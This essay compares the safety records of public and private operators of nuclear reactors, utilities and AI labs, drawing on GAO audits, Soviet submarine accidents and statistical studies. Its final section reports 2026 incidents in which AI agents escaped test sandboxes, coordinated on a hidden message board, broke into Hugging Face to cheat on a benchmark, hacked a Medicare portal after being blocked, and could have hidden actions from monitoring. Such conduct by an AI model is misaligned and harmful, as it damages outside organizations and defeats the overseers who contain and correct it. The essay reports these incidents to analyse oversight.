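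The most thorough outside check came after employees at one of the program's laboratories alleged unsafe conditions. GAO (1991) wrote to more than 4,000 laboratory employees and subcontractor staff and asked anyone with concerns to get in touch outside working hours. The auditors took their own air samples, and a nuclear engineer examined the reactor designs. They reviewed more than 1,700 incident reports on the land-based prototype reactors and concluded that no accident had ever damaged the fuel. They found some old contamination, exposed asbestos and improperly classified documents, but no support for the main allegations. An earlier inquiry, GAO (1980), looked into 17 complaints by two former instructors at a training reactor in Connecticut.

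The 1991 review did not cover reactors at sea, which account for most of the 7,700 reactor-years. It noted that the program had historically been exempt from most outside oversight, and that the amount of classified material had contributed to public mistrust. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no authority over Naval Reactors.

Some later failures are known because the Navy reported them. In 2007 it found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records. In 2014 it removed 34 sailors from the program for cheating on qualification exams at a training reactor in South Carolina. These cases show that even Rickover's system could put people under enough pressure to hide a shortcut. The Navy has clearly not avoided every small error, but these failures were far less serious than a meltdown, which would leave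 radioactive water, sick sailors and a reactor in need of replacement. It would be hard to keep thousands of shipyard workers and former crew members quiet about a meltdown for seventy years.

### Three Soviet accidents

The Soviet Navy's first nuclear submarine got under way on nuclear power in July 1958. The navy's first nuclear submarine with ballistic missiles, K-19, entered service in November 1960, after rushed construction with several fatal accidents. On July 4, 1961, while K-19 was in the North Atlantic, a pipe in the cooling system of one of its two reactors leaked. The crew stopped the chain reaction, but the fission fragments in the fuel kept producing heat, and the reactor had no built-in emergency cooling. The long-range radio had also failed.

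Captain Nikolai Zateyev sent men into the reactor compartment in short shifts to weld a pipe to a vent valve so they could pump in drinking water. The improvised system worked. Eight of the men died within about three weeks, and the rest of the crew left on diesel submarines that had come to help. Specialists still disagree about the cause of the leak, with some blaming a careless weld and others an earlier test that put far too much pressure on the pipes. The Navy later fitted emergency cooling to its submarines, but it swore the crew to secrecy, and the public did not learn the story until around 1990.

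The Soviet submarine K-27 had two reactors cooled by a molten alloy of lead and bismuth. Unlike sodium, the alloy does not burn, but it solidifies below about 125 degrees Celsius and forms solid oxides if air gets in. On May 24, 1968, in the Barents Sea, impurities apparently blocked the flow through part of one core. Power fell suddenly, about a fifth of the fuel melted, and radioactive gas escaped into the submarine. Nine sailors died, by the usual count. Rickover had given up liquid metal after one ship, but the Soviet Navy went on to build a class of fast submarines cooled by the same alloy. In 1982 the Soviet Navy sank K-27, with its fuel still aboard, in about 30 meters of water in an Arctic bay.

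The worst accident happened in port, at Chazhma Bay near Vladivostok, on August 10, 1985. Workers had just refueled the submarine K-431, which had two 70-megawatt pressurized-water reactors. According to most accounts, the lid of one reactor leaked in a test, and they began lifting it with a floating crane to fix the seal. They should have held the control rods in place, but the rods rose with the lid. A passing boat's wake probably rocked the crane, which pulled the rods higher. The reactor became prompt critical, and the resulting steam explosion threw out the lid and the new fuel. Ten men died. *Chazhma Bay, Russia*, a campaign group's account, says more than 290 others were exposed to radiation. The lasting contamination stayed close to the shipyard and did not measurably affect Vladivostok.

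Nearly the same accident had happened twenty years earlier. In February 1965, according to Johnston's *K-11 submarine reactor accident, 1965*, workers refueling K-11 at Severodvinsk set a reactor lid in the wrong position and had to lift it again with the control rods attached, which started a chain reaction. The public record is still poor. Johnston's *K-431 submarine reactor accident, 1985* warns that some writers have confused K-431 with another damaged submarine, K-314. In *The Nuclear Accident Aboard a Nuclear Submarine in Chazhma Bay*, Sarkisov and Vysotskii (2018) call the 1985 accident the largest in the Soviet Navy's history and say that, for security reasons, many specialists did not know about its aftermath for over 30 years. Shipyard workers in the Far East were unlikely to learn from a secret accident on the White Sea, but a physical stop that kept the rods down would have protected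 them even if they had never heard of K-11.

### Two state programs with different results

The National Interest's *A Freak Atomic Accident Destroyed a Russian Nuclear Missile Submarine in 1985* counts eleven Soviet submarines with nuclear accidents, including K-11, and no American ones. Chance is a poor explanation for this gap. If both fleets had the same accident rate and the same amount of reactor time, the chance that all eleven would be Soviet is about 1 in 2,000. If the Soviet fleet had twice as much reactor time, the chance would still be only about 1 percent. The count depends on what the magazine considers an accident, but closing the gap would require several hidden American meltdowns.

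The two programs had much in common:

| | US Navy | Soviet Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the reactors | Federal government | Soviet state |
| Builders | Private firms and public shipyards | State enterprises |
| Secrecy | High | Very high |
| Urgency in the early years | High | High |
| Who set the safety rules | Mostly Naval Reactors | The navy and the industrial ministries |

The US Navy's reactor program was state-owned, secretive, urgent and self-regulated, yet it has had no known reactor accidents. Even together, these four conditions don't make a serious accident inevitable over many decades. They could still make accidents more likely, and a program might need someone like Rickover to overcome them.

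Comparing reactor programs within the United States helps separate the effects of Hyman Rickover's methods from those of American wealth and democracy. The Army and Rickover's Naval Reactors program operated reactors in the same Idaho desert in the same years. On January 3, 1961, an operator at SL-1, a small Army reactor there, pulled the central control rod out much too far by hand. The reactor became prompt critical, and the steam explosion killed all three men present. The Army's design allowed one rod to cause a disaster, whereas Naval Reactors required its reactors to stay shut down even with one rod all the way out.

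The government owned both the nuclear weapons complex and the Navy's reactor program, Naval Reactors, and used some of the same contractors to run them. General Electric ran Hanford, a weapons site, and the Navy's Knolls laboratory, and Westinghouse ran the Navy's Bettis laboratory and later Hanford. In 1987, GAO told the Senate that more than 20 of its reports had described unresolved safety and environmental problems at the Department of Energy's defense sites. In 1991, in testimony quoted by the Naval Reactors alumni association, GAO said it was a pleasure to discuss "a positive program in DOE", meaning Naval Reactors. The shared owner and contractors can't explain why GAO's assessments differed.

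But Naval Reactors also had an easier job in some respects. Sailors sleep within a few dozen meters of the reactor, so a careless captain endangers himself and his ship, whereas Hanford's managers mostly endangered people downwind who did not know about it. The Navy also wants to visit foreign ports, and a single serious leak could close many of them. Its reactors stay sealed for years, while plutonium plants have to dissolve their fuel. Even so, Naval Reactors estimates its own cleanup bill at $6.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026). That is about 1 percent of the department's total.

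The comparison with the Soviet Union has more serious confounders. The United States had more money, better steel and welding, and private suppliers that Rickover could reject. Soviet designers usually put two high-powered reactors in each submarine, partly to catch up with American boats. The Soviet Navy relied heavily on conscripts, while American operators were volunteers who served for years after their training. A Soviet engineer who refused to approve a submarine had no Congress or free press to turn to. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, and with only two navies, nobody can measure their effects separately.

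Rickover might be another confounder, since a government cannot count on finding someone like him, but most of the program's 7,700 reactor-years came after he retired in 1982. His successors inherited his rules, his schools and his legal powers, and they have kept the record intact for more than forty years. They have also kept the same basic type of reactor, so their experience is better evidence about preserving a safe design than about rapidly developing a new one.

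## Statistical comparisons of public and private operators

Researchers have also compared public and private operators across thousands of workers, power plants and water utilities, much larger samples than two navies. Most of the failures in these samples are small and common, such as broken bones and missed water tests.

### Injuries in the weapons complex

In December 1945 the National Safety Council, a nonprofit that promotes workplace safety, gave the Manhattan Project an award for its safety record. *Safety* (2014), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, reports that the project counted 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945, and put its injury rate about 62 percent below that of private industry. It adds that these figures cover Oak Ridge and Hanford, where 54 of the 62 dead were construction workers. Wellerstein's *How to die at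 Los Alamos* (2015) describes another 24 deaths at Los Alamos up to September 1946, including those of Daghlian and Slotin, a ten-year-old boy who drowned in a pond, and three janitors who drank wine mixed with antifreeze.

Wellerstein divides the 62 deaths by about 500,000 workers and gets a risk of about one in ten thousand. But many of them stayed only a few months, so the yearly risk was higher. The whole project's payroll peaked at about 130,000 people in 1944. If Oak Ridge and Hanford averaged 100,000 workers over those two and a half years, about 25 in every 100,000 died each year. The average for all American workers was roughly 30, and construction was much more dangerous than most work, so the project's record still looks good.

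The American program's safety record stayed good after the war. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Operational accidents and radiation exposure experience* counts 321 deaths and 19,225 lost-time injuries (those that keep someone off work) among its staff and contractors from 1943 to 1975. There were 2.75 such injuries per million hours worked, which implies about 7 billion hours, or 3.5 million years of full-time work. The death rate was therefore about 9 per 100,000 workers a year. In 1960 the rate was about 21 for all American workers and 10 for manufacturing alone. The Commission's rate compares well even with manufacturing, because more than half of its deaths happened in construction, which is more dangerous.

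The Commission's injury rate varied greatly with the type of work, as the Atomic Energy Commission's *A Summary of Industrial Accidents in USAEC Facilities* shows:

| Type of work | Lost-time injuries per million hours, 1959 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Research | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Services | 3.05 | 2.30 |
| Construction, cost-plus contracts | 4.64 | 4.23 |
| Construction, lump-sum contracts | 16.72 | 13.35 |
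| All work | 2.17 | 1.71 |

Builders who were paid a lump sum had more than three times the injury rate of builders whose costs the government reimbursed. A lump-sum builder keeps whatever it saves by hurrying or skimping on scaffolding, while a cost-plus builder can charge the government for time and equipment. The two groups may also have done different jobs, which could explain part of the gap. But both groups were private firms working for the same government, so contract terms may affect safety a good deal even when the type of owner stays the same.

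These figures are weak evidence about catastrophes. Only six of the 321 deaths had nuclear causes: radiation killed three workers, and blast and flying debris killed the other three. The injury rate therefore mainly reflects falls, vehicles and machinery. A manager can lower it with guardrails and better boots without changing how the plant stores its waste or how far one control rod can move. The Commission had its safest year up to then in 1960. On January 3, 1961, the SL-1 reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its crew.

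Injury rates also leave out people off the site and diseases that take years to appear. The Safety Council honored the Manhattan Project at the end of Hanford's worst year for iodine releases, which did not count as injuries. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Stafford Warren, the project's medical chief, believed that ordinary industrial practices were good enough unless workers showed "prompt, clear-cut biological changes". Most cancers caused by radiation develop without such changes.

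Private companies have made the same mistake. On April 20, 2010, managers from BP and the drilling company Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The rig exploded that evening, killing eleven people.

### When the violator is a government

Breaches of safety rules are a somewhat better guide to how carefully an operator behaves. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities under two federal laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. They chose types of facility that do much the same work under either kind of owner:

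| Facilities | Total | Publicly owned | Years studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants | 3,102 | 346 | 2000–2011 |
| Hospitals | 1,009 | 186 | 2000–2011 |
| Water utilities serving at least 10,000 people | 4,277 | 3,797 | 2010–2013 |

The comparisons were adjusted for differences such as past violations, state, year, and local poverty and unemployment. Public power plants and hospitals were about 9 percent more likely than private ones to be violating air pollution rules in a given year. They were also about 20 percent more likely to be "high-priority violators", a label for serious and often persistent failures. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations than private ones, such as too much of a contaminant, and 29 percent more monitoring violations, such as missed tests and late reports. All four differences were statistically significant.

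The percentages for water understate the gap between otherwise similar utilities, because Konisky and Teodoro divided the difference their model predicted for a typical Colorado utility by the average for the whole sample. Under their model, a public utility commits about 62 percent more health violations than a similar private one (95 percent interval: 25 to 109 percent) and 73 percent more monitoring violations (40 to 115 percent). Health violations were rare under both kinds of owner, about one per utility every seven years.

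The evidence on punishment is more mixed. Regulators were about 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that broke the air rules than a private one, a statistically significant difference. They were also 1 percent less likely to impose any penalty on the public plants and hospitals, and 3 percent less likely to take formal action against a public water utility, but chance could easily explain both differences.

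Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics, which makes the rules harder for public agencies to follow and harder for regulators to enforce against them. A company can often raise its prices to pay for new equipment, but the manager of a city utility has to persuade elected officials, who may prefer low water bills. A fine on a public agency takes money from the same public the regulator is supposed to protect. A regulator also cannot credibly threaten to close a town's only water supply or, in their example, put the US Navy out of business.

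Public agencies also have allies who can change the law. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish. Congress then exempted the dam. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had anticipated such problems in a 1977 essay, concluding that "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible."

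There are reasons to be cautious about this result. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large facility covered by the air law, public ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to how much the facilities vary. An earlier study of water utilities by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its results broadly agree with theirs. A public operator may also have to serve a poor town that no company wants to, and statistical controls can account for only part of that disadvantage.

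Most of the public facilities were local. Towns, counties and special districts owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the water utilities, while the federal government owned only 15 of the power plants. A national AGI project would not have a small town's budget problems, so that part of the explanation for the violations would not apply to it. But it would probably have more powerful political protectors than a local utility, which makes the evidence on lenient enforcement more relevant than the evidence on violations.

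Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) says that privatization is not the only solution and suggests giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

### Reactors sold to independent producers

Around 2000, several US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Before the sales, state regulators had generally let the utilities charge enough to cover their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, so they lost revenue whenever a reactor stood idle. Some policymakers feared they would neglect safety to save money.

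Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a method called difference-in-differences. She compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not:

effect of the sale = (after − before, sold reactors) − (after − before, unsold reactors)

Suppose that emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at unsold ones. The estimated effect of a sale would be −0.4 − (−0.3) = −0.1, or 0.1 fewer shutdowns a year. Subtracting the change at unsold reactors removes nationwide trends, such as the effect of a new federal rule. The method only works if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. If utilities sold reactors that were about to improve anyway, the estimate would count that improvement as an effect of the sale.

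Hausman's measures of safety included initiating events (unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction), fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation doses. In her account of the research for the London School of Economics, she reports that all of them fell after the sales. She describes the estimates as noisy, because unsafe events are infrequent, but says they held up under several versions of the analysis. The measures fell even though the sold reactors were running more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

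Her explanation is that safer operation was also more profitable. A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so its owner starts losing money as soon as a malfunction shuts it down, and loses a great deal if the shutdown lasts for weeks. A utility that could recover its costs from customers had less reason to worry about this. The Atomic Energy Commission's builders seem to have shown the opposite pattern, with more injuries when they bore their own costs. Part of the reason is that a builder saves money by hurrying and may never pay much for an injured worker.

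Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found that the sales had a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect was not significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. An effect that depends heavily on two years is weak evidence that the sales made reactors safer. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same journal.

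The two sides disagree about whether the sales improved safety, but neither found that the sales made it worse, so these data give little support to the fear that competition would quickly lead to careless operation. But a serious hazard can develop without causing an initiating event. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a private plant in Ohio, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep into the reactor's steel lid while the reactor kept running. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the cooling water.

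A sample of about a hundred reactors is also far too small to measure the risk of a meltdown. Suppose the risk is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the sales made it ten times higher. The fifty or so reactors that changed hands would still have had about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a meltdown. Hausman acknowledges that the risk of catastrophe is not directly measurable and that her results depend on the assumption that it rises and falls with smaller events.

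Private companies owned most of the reactors both before and after the sales, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed all of them, so the study doesn't compare states with firms. Because the sales changed both the owner and how the owner earned money, the study can't fully separate the two effects. Hausman thinks the results depended on a strong regulator that could shut down an unsafe plant. She also warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, and that limited liability for a catastrophe leaves private owners with too little reason to prevent one.

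### Five disasters

Both kinds of owner have had catastrophes:

| Disaster | Operator | Main causes | Outside oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private US utility | Stuck valve, misleading instruments, poor training | Independent regulator, preoccupied with larger pipe breaks |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, a US company | Water in a tank of toxic gas-forming liquid, with safety equipment out of service | A few inspectors with little relevant expertise |
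| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet state | Unstable reactor design, a badly run test, disabled safety systems | A state committee too weak to overrule the ministries |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | BP and Transocean | Faulty cement, a misread pressure test, failed emergency valves | An agency that also collected oil revenue |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Tepco, a private Japanese utility | Tsunami that flooded backup power | An agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power |

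Bhopal killed the most people by far in the short term. Indian officials attributed more than 3,000 deaths to the gas, and other estimates are several times higher. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within a few months, and United Nations agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. The radiation from Fukushima caused no immediate deaths, but more than 150,000 people left their homes, and many elderly people died from the strain of the evacuation.

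This list can't show which kind of owner is more dangerous, because it consists of famous cases and doesn't account for how much each kind of owner operates. Adding the Banqiao Dam would give a very different impression. The Chinese state owned the dam, which collapsed in a typhoon in August 1975, and the disaster killed at least tens of thousands of people.

The causes of these accidents are more informative than the death tolls. At Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima, people inside the responsible organizations knew about the hazard beforehand. Soviet specialists saw in 1983 that inserting the control rods of a similar reactor could briefly raise its power, but the operators at Chernobyl did not get a proper warning. American auditors from Union Carbide listed serious hazards at Bhopal in 1982. Tepco's engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 meters at Fukushima,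 but managers asked for further study instead of building defenses. Secrecy was an additional obstacle in the Soviet program, although Tepco also delayed without it.

Money mattered more directly at Bhopal, where the plant was losing money and its owners were trying to sell it. Managers had reduced the staff and switched off the refrigeration meant to keep the dangerous liquid cool. This is close to the case Hausman warns about, in which an owner sees no future profits to protect. A state plant could run at a loss without cutting maintenance, but only if officials were willing to pay for it.

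### Ownership or outside regulation?

Weak or conflicted oversight appears in these disasters more consistently than either public or private ownership. The agencies that regulated Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima had a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's, because their governments also expected them, or the ministry above them, to help the industry grow. At Tokaimura, the regulator shared the private operator's belief that a criticality accident could not happen.

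Investigators look for weak oversight after every disaster and usually find some, but nobody has counted the poorly regulated plants that never had a serious accident. France's state-owned utility, EDF, has operated more than fifty reactors without a large release of radiation, even though its regulator did not become an independent authority until 2006. Naval Reactors has also done well while setting its own rules. An outside regulator is evidently not the only way to keep an operator careful.

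Companies can also monitor each other. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. Wolak and Taylor, who compare the regulation of risk in nuclear power and finance, credit it with thorough monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. The utilities had good reason to cooperate, because another accident at one company could have closed the others' reactors. They also knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act if the institute failed. A government with a single AGI project would have no domestic peers to monitor it, and its foreign rivals would be unlikely to help.

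Ownership still matters if, as Konisky and Teodoro argue, it affects how well regulation works. The weapons sites were an extreme case, because for decades no outside body had authority over nuclear safety at most of them. But the statistical gap between public and private operators is modest compared with the differences among state operators. A public water utility might commit 70 percent more violations than a private one, while among state-run navies, the Soviet navy had about eleven known reactor accidents and the American navy had none.

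The TVA's history suggests that a regulator's powers can matter more than who owns the plant. The utility resisted the Clean Air Act for years and got its exemption for the Tellico Dam. But its reactors needed licenses from the NRC. By August 1985, the TVA had shut down all five of its operating reactors because of doubts about their safety, and it could not restart them until the NRC was satisfied. The first returned to service in 1988 and the last in 2007.

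## Incident reports from AI companies and government AI work

American AI companies don't need a license like the TVA's to train or test a model, so most of what outsiders know about accidents at the leading companies comes from the companies themselves. In 2026, several of them admitted that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organizations' computers.

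### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep agents off the internet and, in most tests, away from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out of the sandboxes, left messages for one another on an improvised message board, and searched outside services for answers to their test questions. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

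The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of the tasks may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but many kept attacking because they wrongly believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Other agents declined, and a few tried to stop the copying of private data.

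The damage was limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement, and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's agents had by then turned back to OpenAI's own research network, and a security alert there on July 19 led the company to investigate. The next day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and it disclosed this on July 21, ten days after the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies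 say*.

Ten days is quick, but the trouble had started two months earlier. An agent left the first note for other agents on May 12, and another agent reached the internet on May 26. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the people who handled it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They repaired the software and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Like the people who handled the outage, Sandia's engineers and the operators at Three Mile Island had needed information that somebody else in the system already had.

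OpenAI also had working software that monitors the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it was not using that software on these tests. The company says the version it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The tests also lacked some of the protections that OpenAI's public products have. When OpenAI later restored the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test fell by a factor of more than 100.

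OpenAI tested with fewer protections because it wanted to know what the models were capable of. Criticality experiments involve the same difficulty, and Los Alamos eventually dealt with it by keeping people at a distance. OpenAI had little else in place when its sandbox failed.

Afterwards OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and required monitoring for all training and testing in which comparable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

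### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search its old records, where it found an earlier break-in. In June, an internal agent researching medical spending in Australia hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance, after the portal blocked its request for certain information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more troubled, because the agent had worked around the block and OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government.

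The usual dates are June 18 for the break-in and September 10 for OpenAI's warning, which are 84 days apart. But June 18 is an American date and September 10 an Australian one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives both in Australian time, using documents tabled in parliament, and this makes the gap 83 days:

| Event | Australian date | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
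| The agent enters the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | August 12 at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | September 10 | 83 |
| The prime minister's office hears about it | September 19 | 92 |
| Albanese announces it | September 24 | 97 |

OpenAI had some excuse for the first 54 days, because it found the incident in a review of billions of agent runs. It then waited at least 29 more days to tell the agency. That delay is harder to defend, because the message fit in a short email.

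The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of it four days later. The government's security systems had also failed to detect the intruder in June. If a government wants companies to report within hours, it will also need staff to read the reports promptly.

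In November Albanese accepted every recommendation of a government review, including mandatory reporting of AI incidents and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. He plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament in October that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review made 18 recommendations and that the government did not publish its full report. The government did release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator asked for them.

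### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organizations during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest test was in April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

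Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during tests in May. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian-language report, counts Google as at least the fourth major developer to admit such a case in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The public information on the Google and Meta cases is much less detailed than OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face case, so these two cases add to the number of companies involved but explain little about causes.

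| Incident | First break-in | Developer's public admission | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11 | July 21 | 10 days |
| OpenAI and Medicare | June 19 | September 24 | 97 days |
| Anthropic and three organizations | April | July 30 | 3 to 4 months |
| Google and three companies | May | By late September | Less than 5 months |

These lags are far shorter than the 36 years it took for the Green Run to become public. But the short lag was in the case where the victim had already raised the alarm. The nuclear record shows the same pattern, although AI agents leave detailed logs that investigators can search later.

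Incident counts are a poor basis for ranking the companies. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The number is large partly because OpenAI looked for such activity, and a company that never searched its logs would appear safer.

The number of runs is also very large. If OpenAI's review covered two billion runs, 100 organizations would be one for every 20 million runs. An engineer might call that rate low, but a company that performs billions of runs will still have incidents regularly. The runs also aren't independent, since hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together.

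### Who can check the companies

OpenAI let the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. They published their report on August 26, 46 days after the break-in and the same day OpenAI published its own. In a separate pilot review, they found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said on October 22 that they had not verified the fixes.

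This is more outside scrutiny than the weapons plants allowed for most of their history, but OpenAI could end the arrangement. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost some of its access in 2026 despite having a legal right to information, and METR has no comparable right.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers, and that the firings have intimidated their former colleagues. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

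Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. Companies have secrets to protect, and an employee who sincerely cares about safety can still mishandle them. Either way, reporting could suffer, because the next researcher who finds something worrying has to guess whether they will lose their job for talking to METR. Officers in the Strategic Air Command had to make a similar judgment before an inspection.

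The companies also revised their early statements. OpenAI later reported that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that its Astra model had not taken part in the attack. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure of public reporting, as long as the company dates and explains its corrections instead of silently replacing the old text. Kyshtym supports this view, because the first official Soviet figure for the release was badly incomplete and needed correcting.

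### Pauses and a shelved model

Critics of private AI development often argue that a company in a race cannot afford to stop. OpenAI stopped twice within about two months.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company moved staff to security and safety work, and said this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research." It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

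Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its authorization. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. This looks like a large improvement, but OpenAI designed both the model and the test, and a model with a true violation rate of 3 percent could still record none in, for example, 100 trials.

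The second stop came on September 20, less than four weeks after OpenAI had published its new safeguards. A research model took advantage of a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, and the company fixed the flaws they had found and cut off the models' internet access. Training resumed on October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

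During that pause, OpenAI also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend), including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what it was authorized to do or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

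So commercial pressure did not prevent OpenAI from stopping, but the company may not have given up much. It continued to sell other models, and it lists the launch of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, while training of the most capable models was on hold. On November 17, seven weeks after shelving the previous version, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. By then it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its rival Anthropic was days away from a stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

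Stopping may also have been good business, because another attack on an outside company could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. Investors might have preferred a short pause to a second scandal. Hausman made a similar argument about reactor owners. The incentive is weaker when the people harmed never find out. Australia, for example, would not have known about the Medicare break-in if OpenAI had kept quiet.

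Nuclear operators have stopped work for as little as a few days, at Y-12 in 1958, and as long as several years, at Los Alamos after 2013. But Los Alamos had no competitor about to take its customers. OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a company can decide on its own to stop for days or weeks, but almost no evidence about whether it would stop for a year or stay stopped if a rival went ahead.

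### Governments as testers and users

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar accident in late July 2026, when agents in its test runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack days earlier. Dubach notes that OpenAI described the institute's incident, and another involving the testing firm Irregular, as separate from that attack.

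The institute was not selling a product or racing competitors to market, so commercial pressure is a poor explanation for what went wrong there. Containing a capable agent seems to be difficult no matter who runs the test. The case is weaker evidence about a state laboratory that builds its own models, because the institute works with models that companies have trained, and training affects how a model behaves when a task proves impossible.

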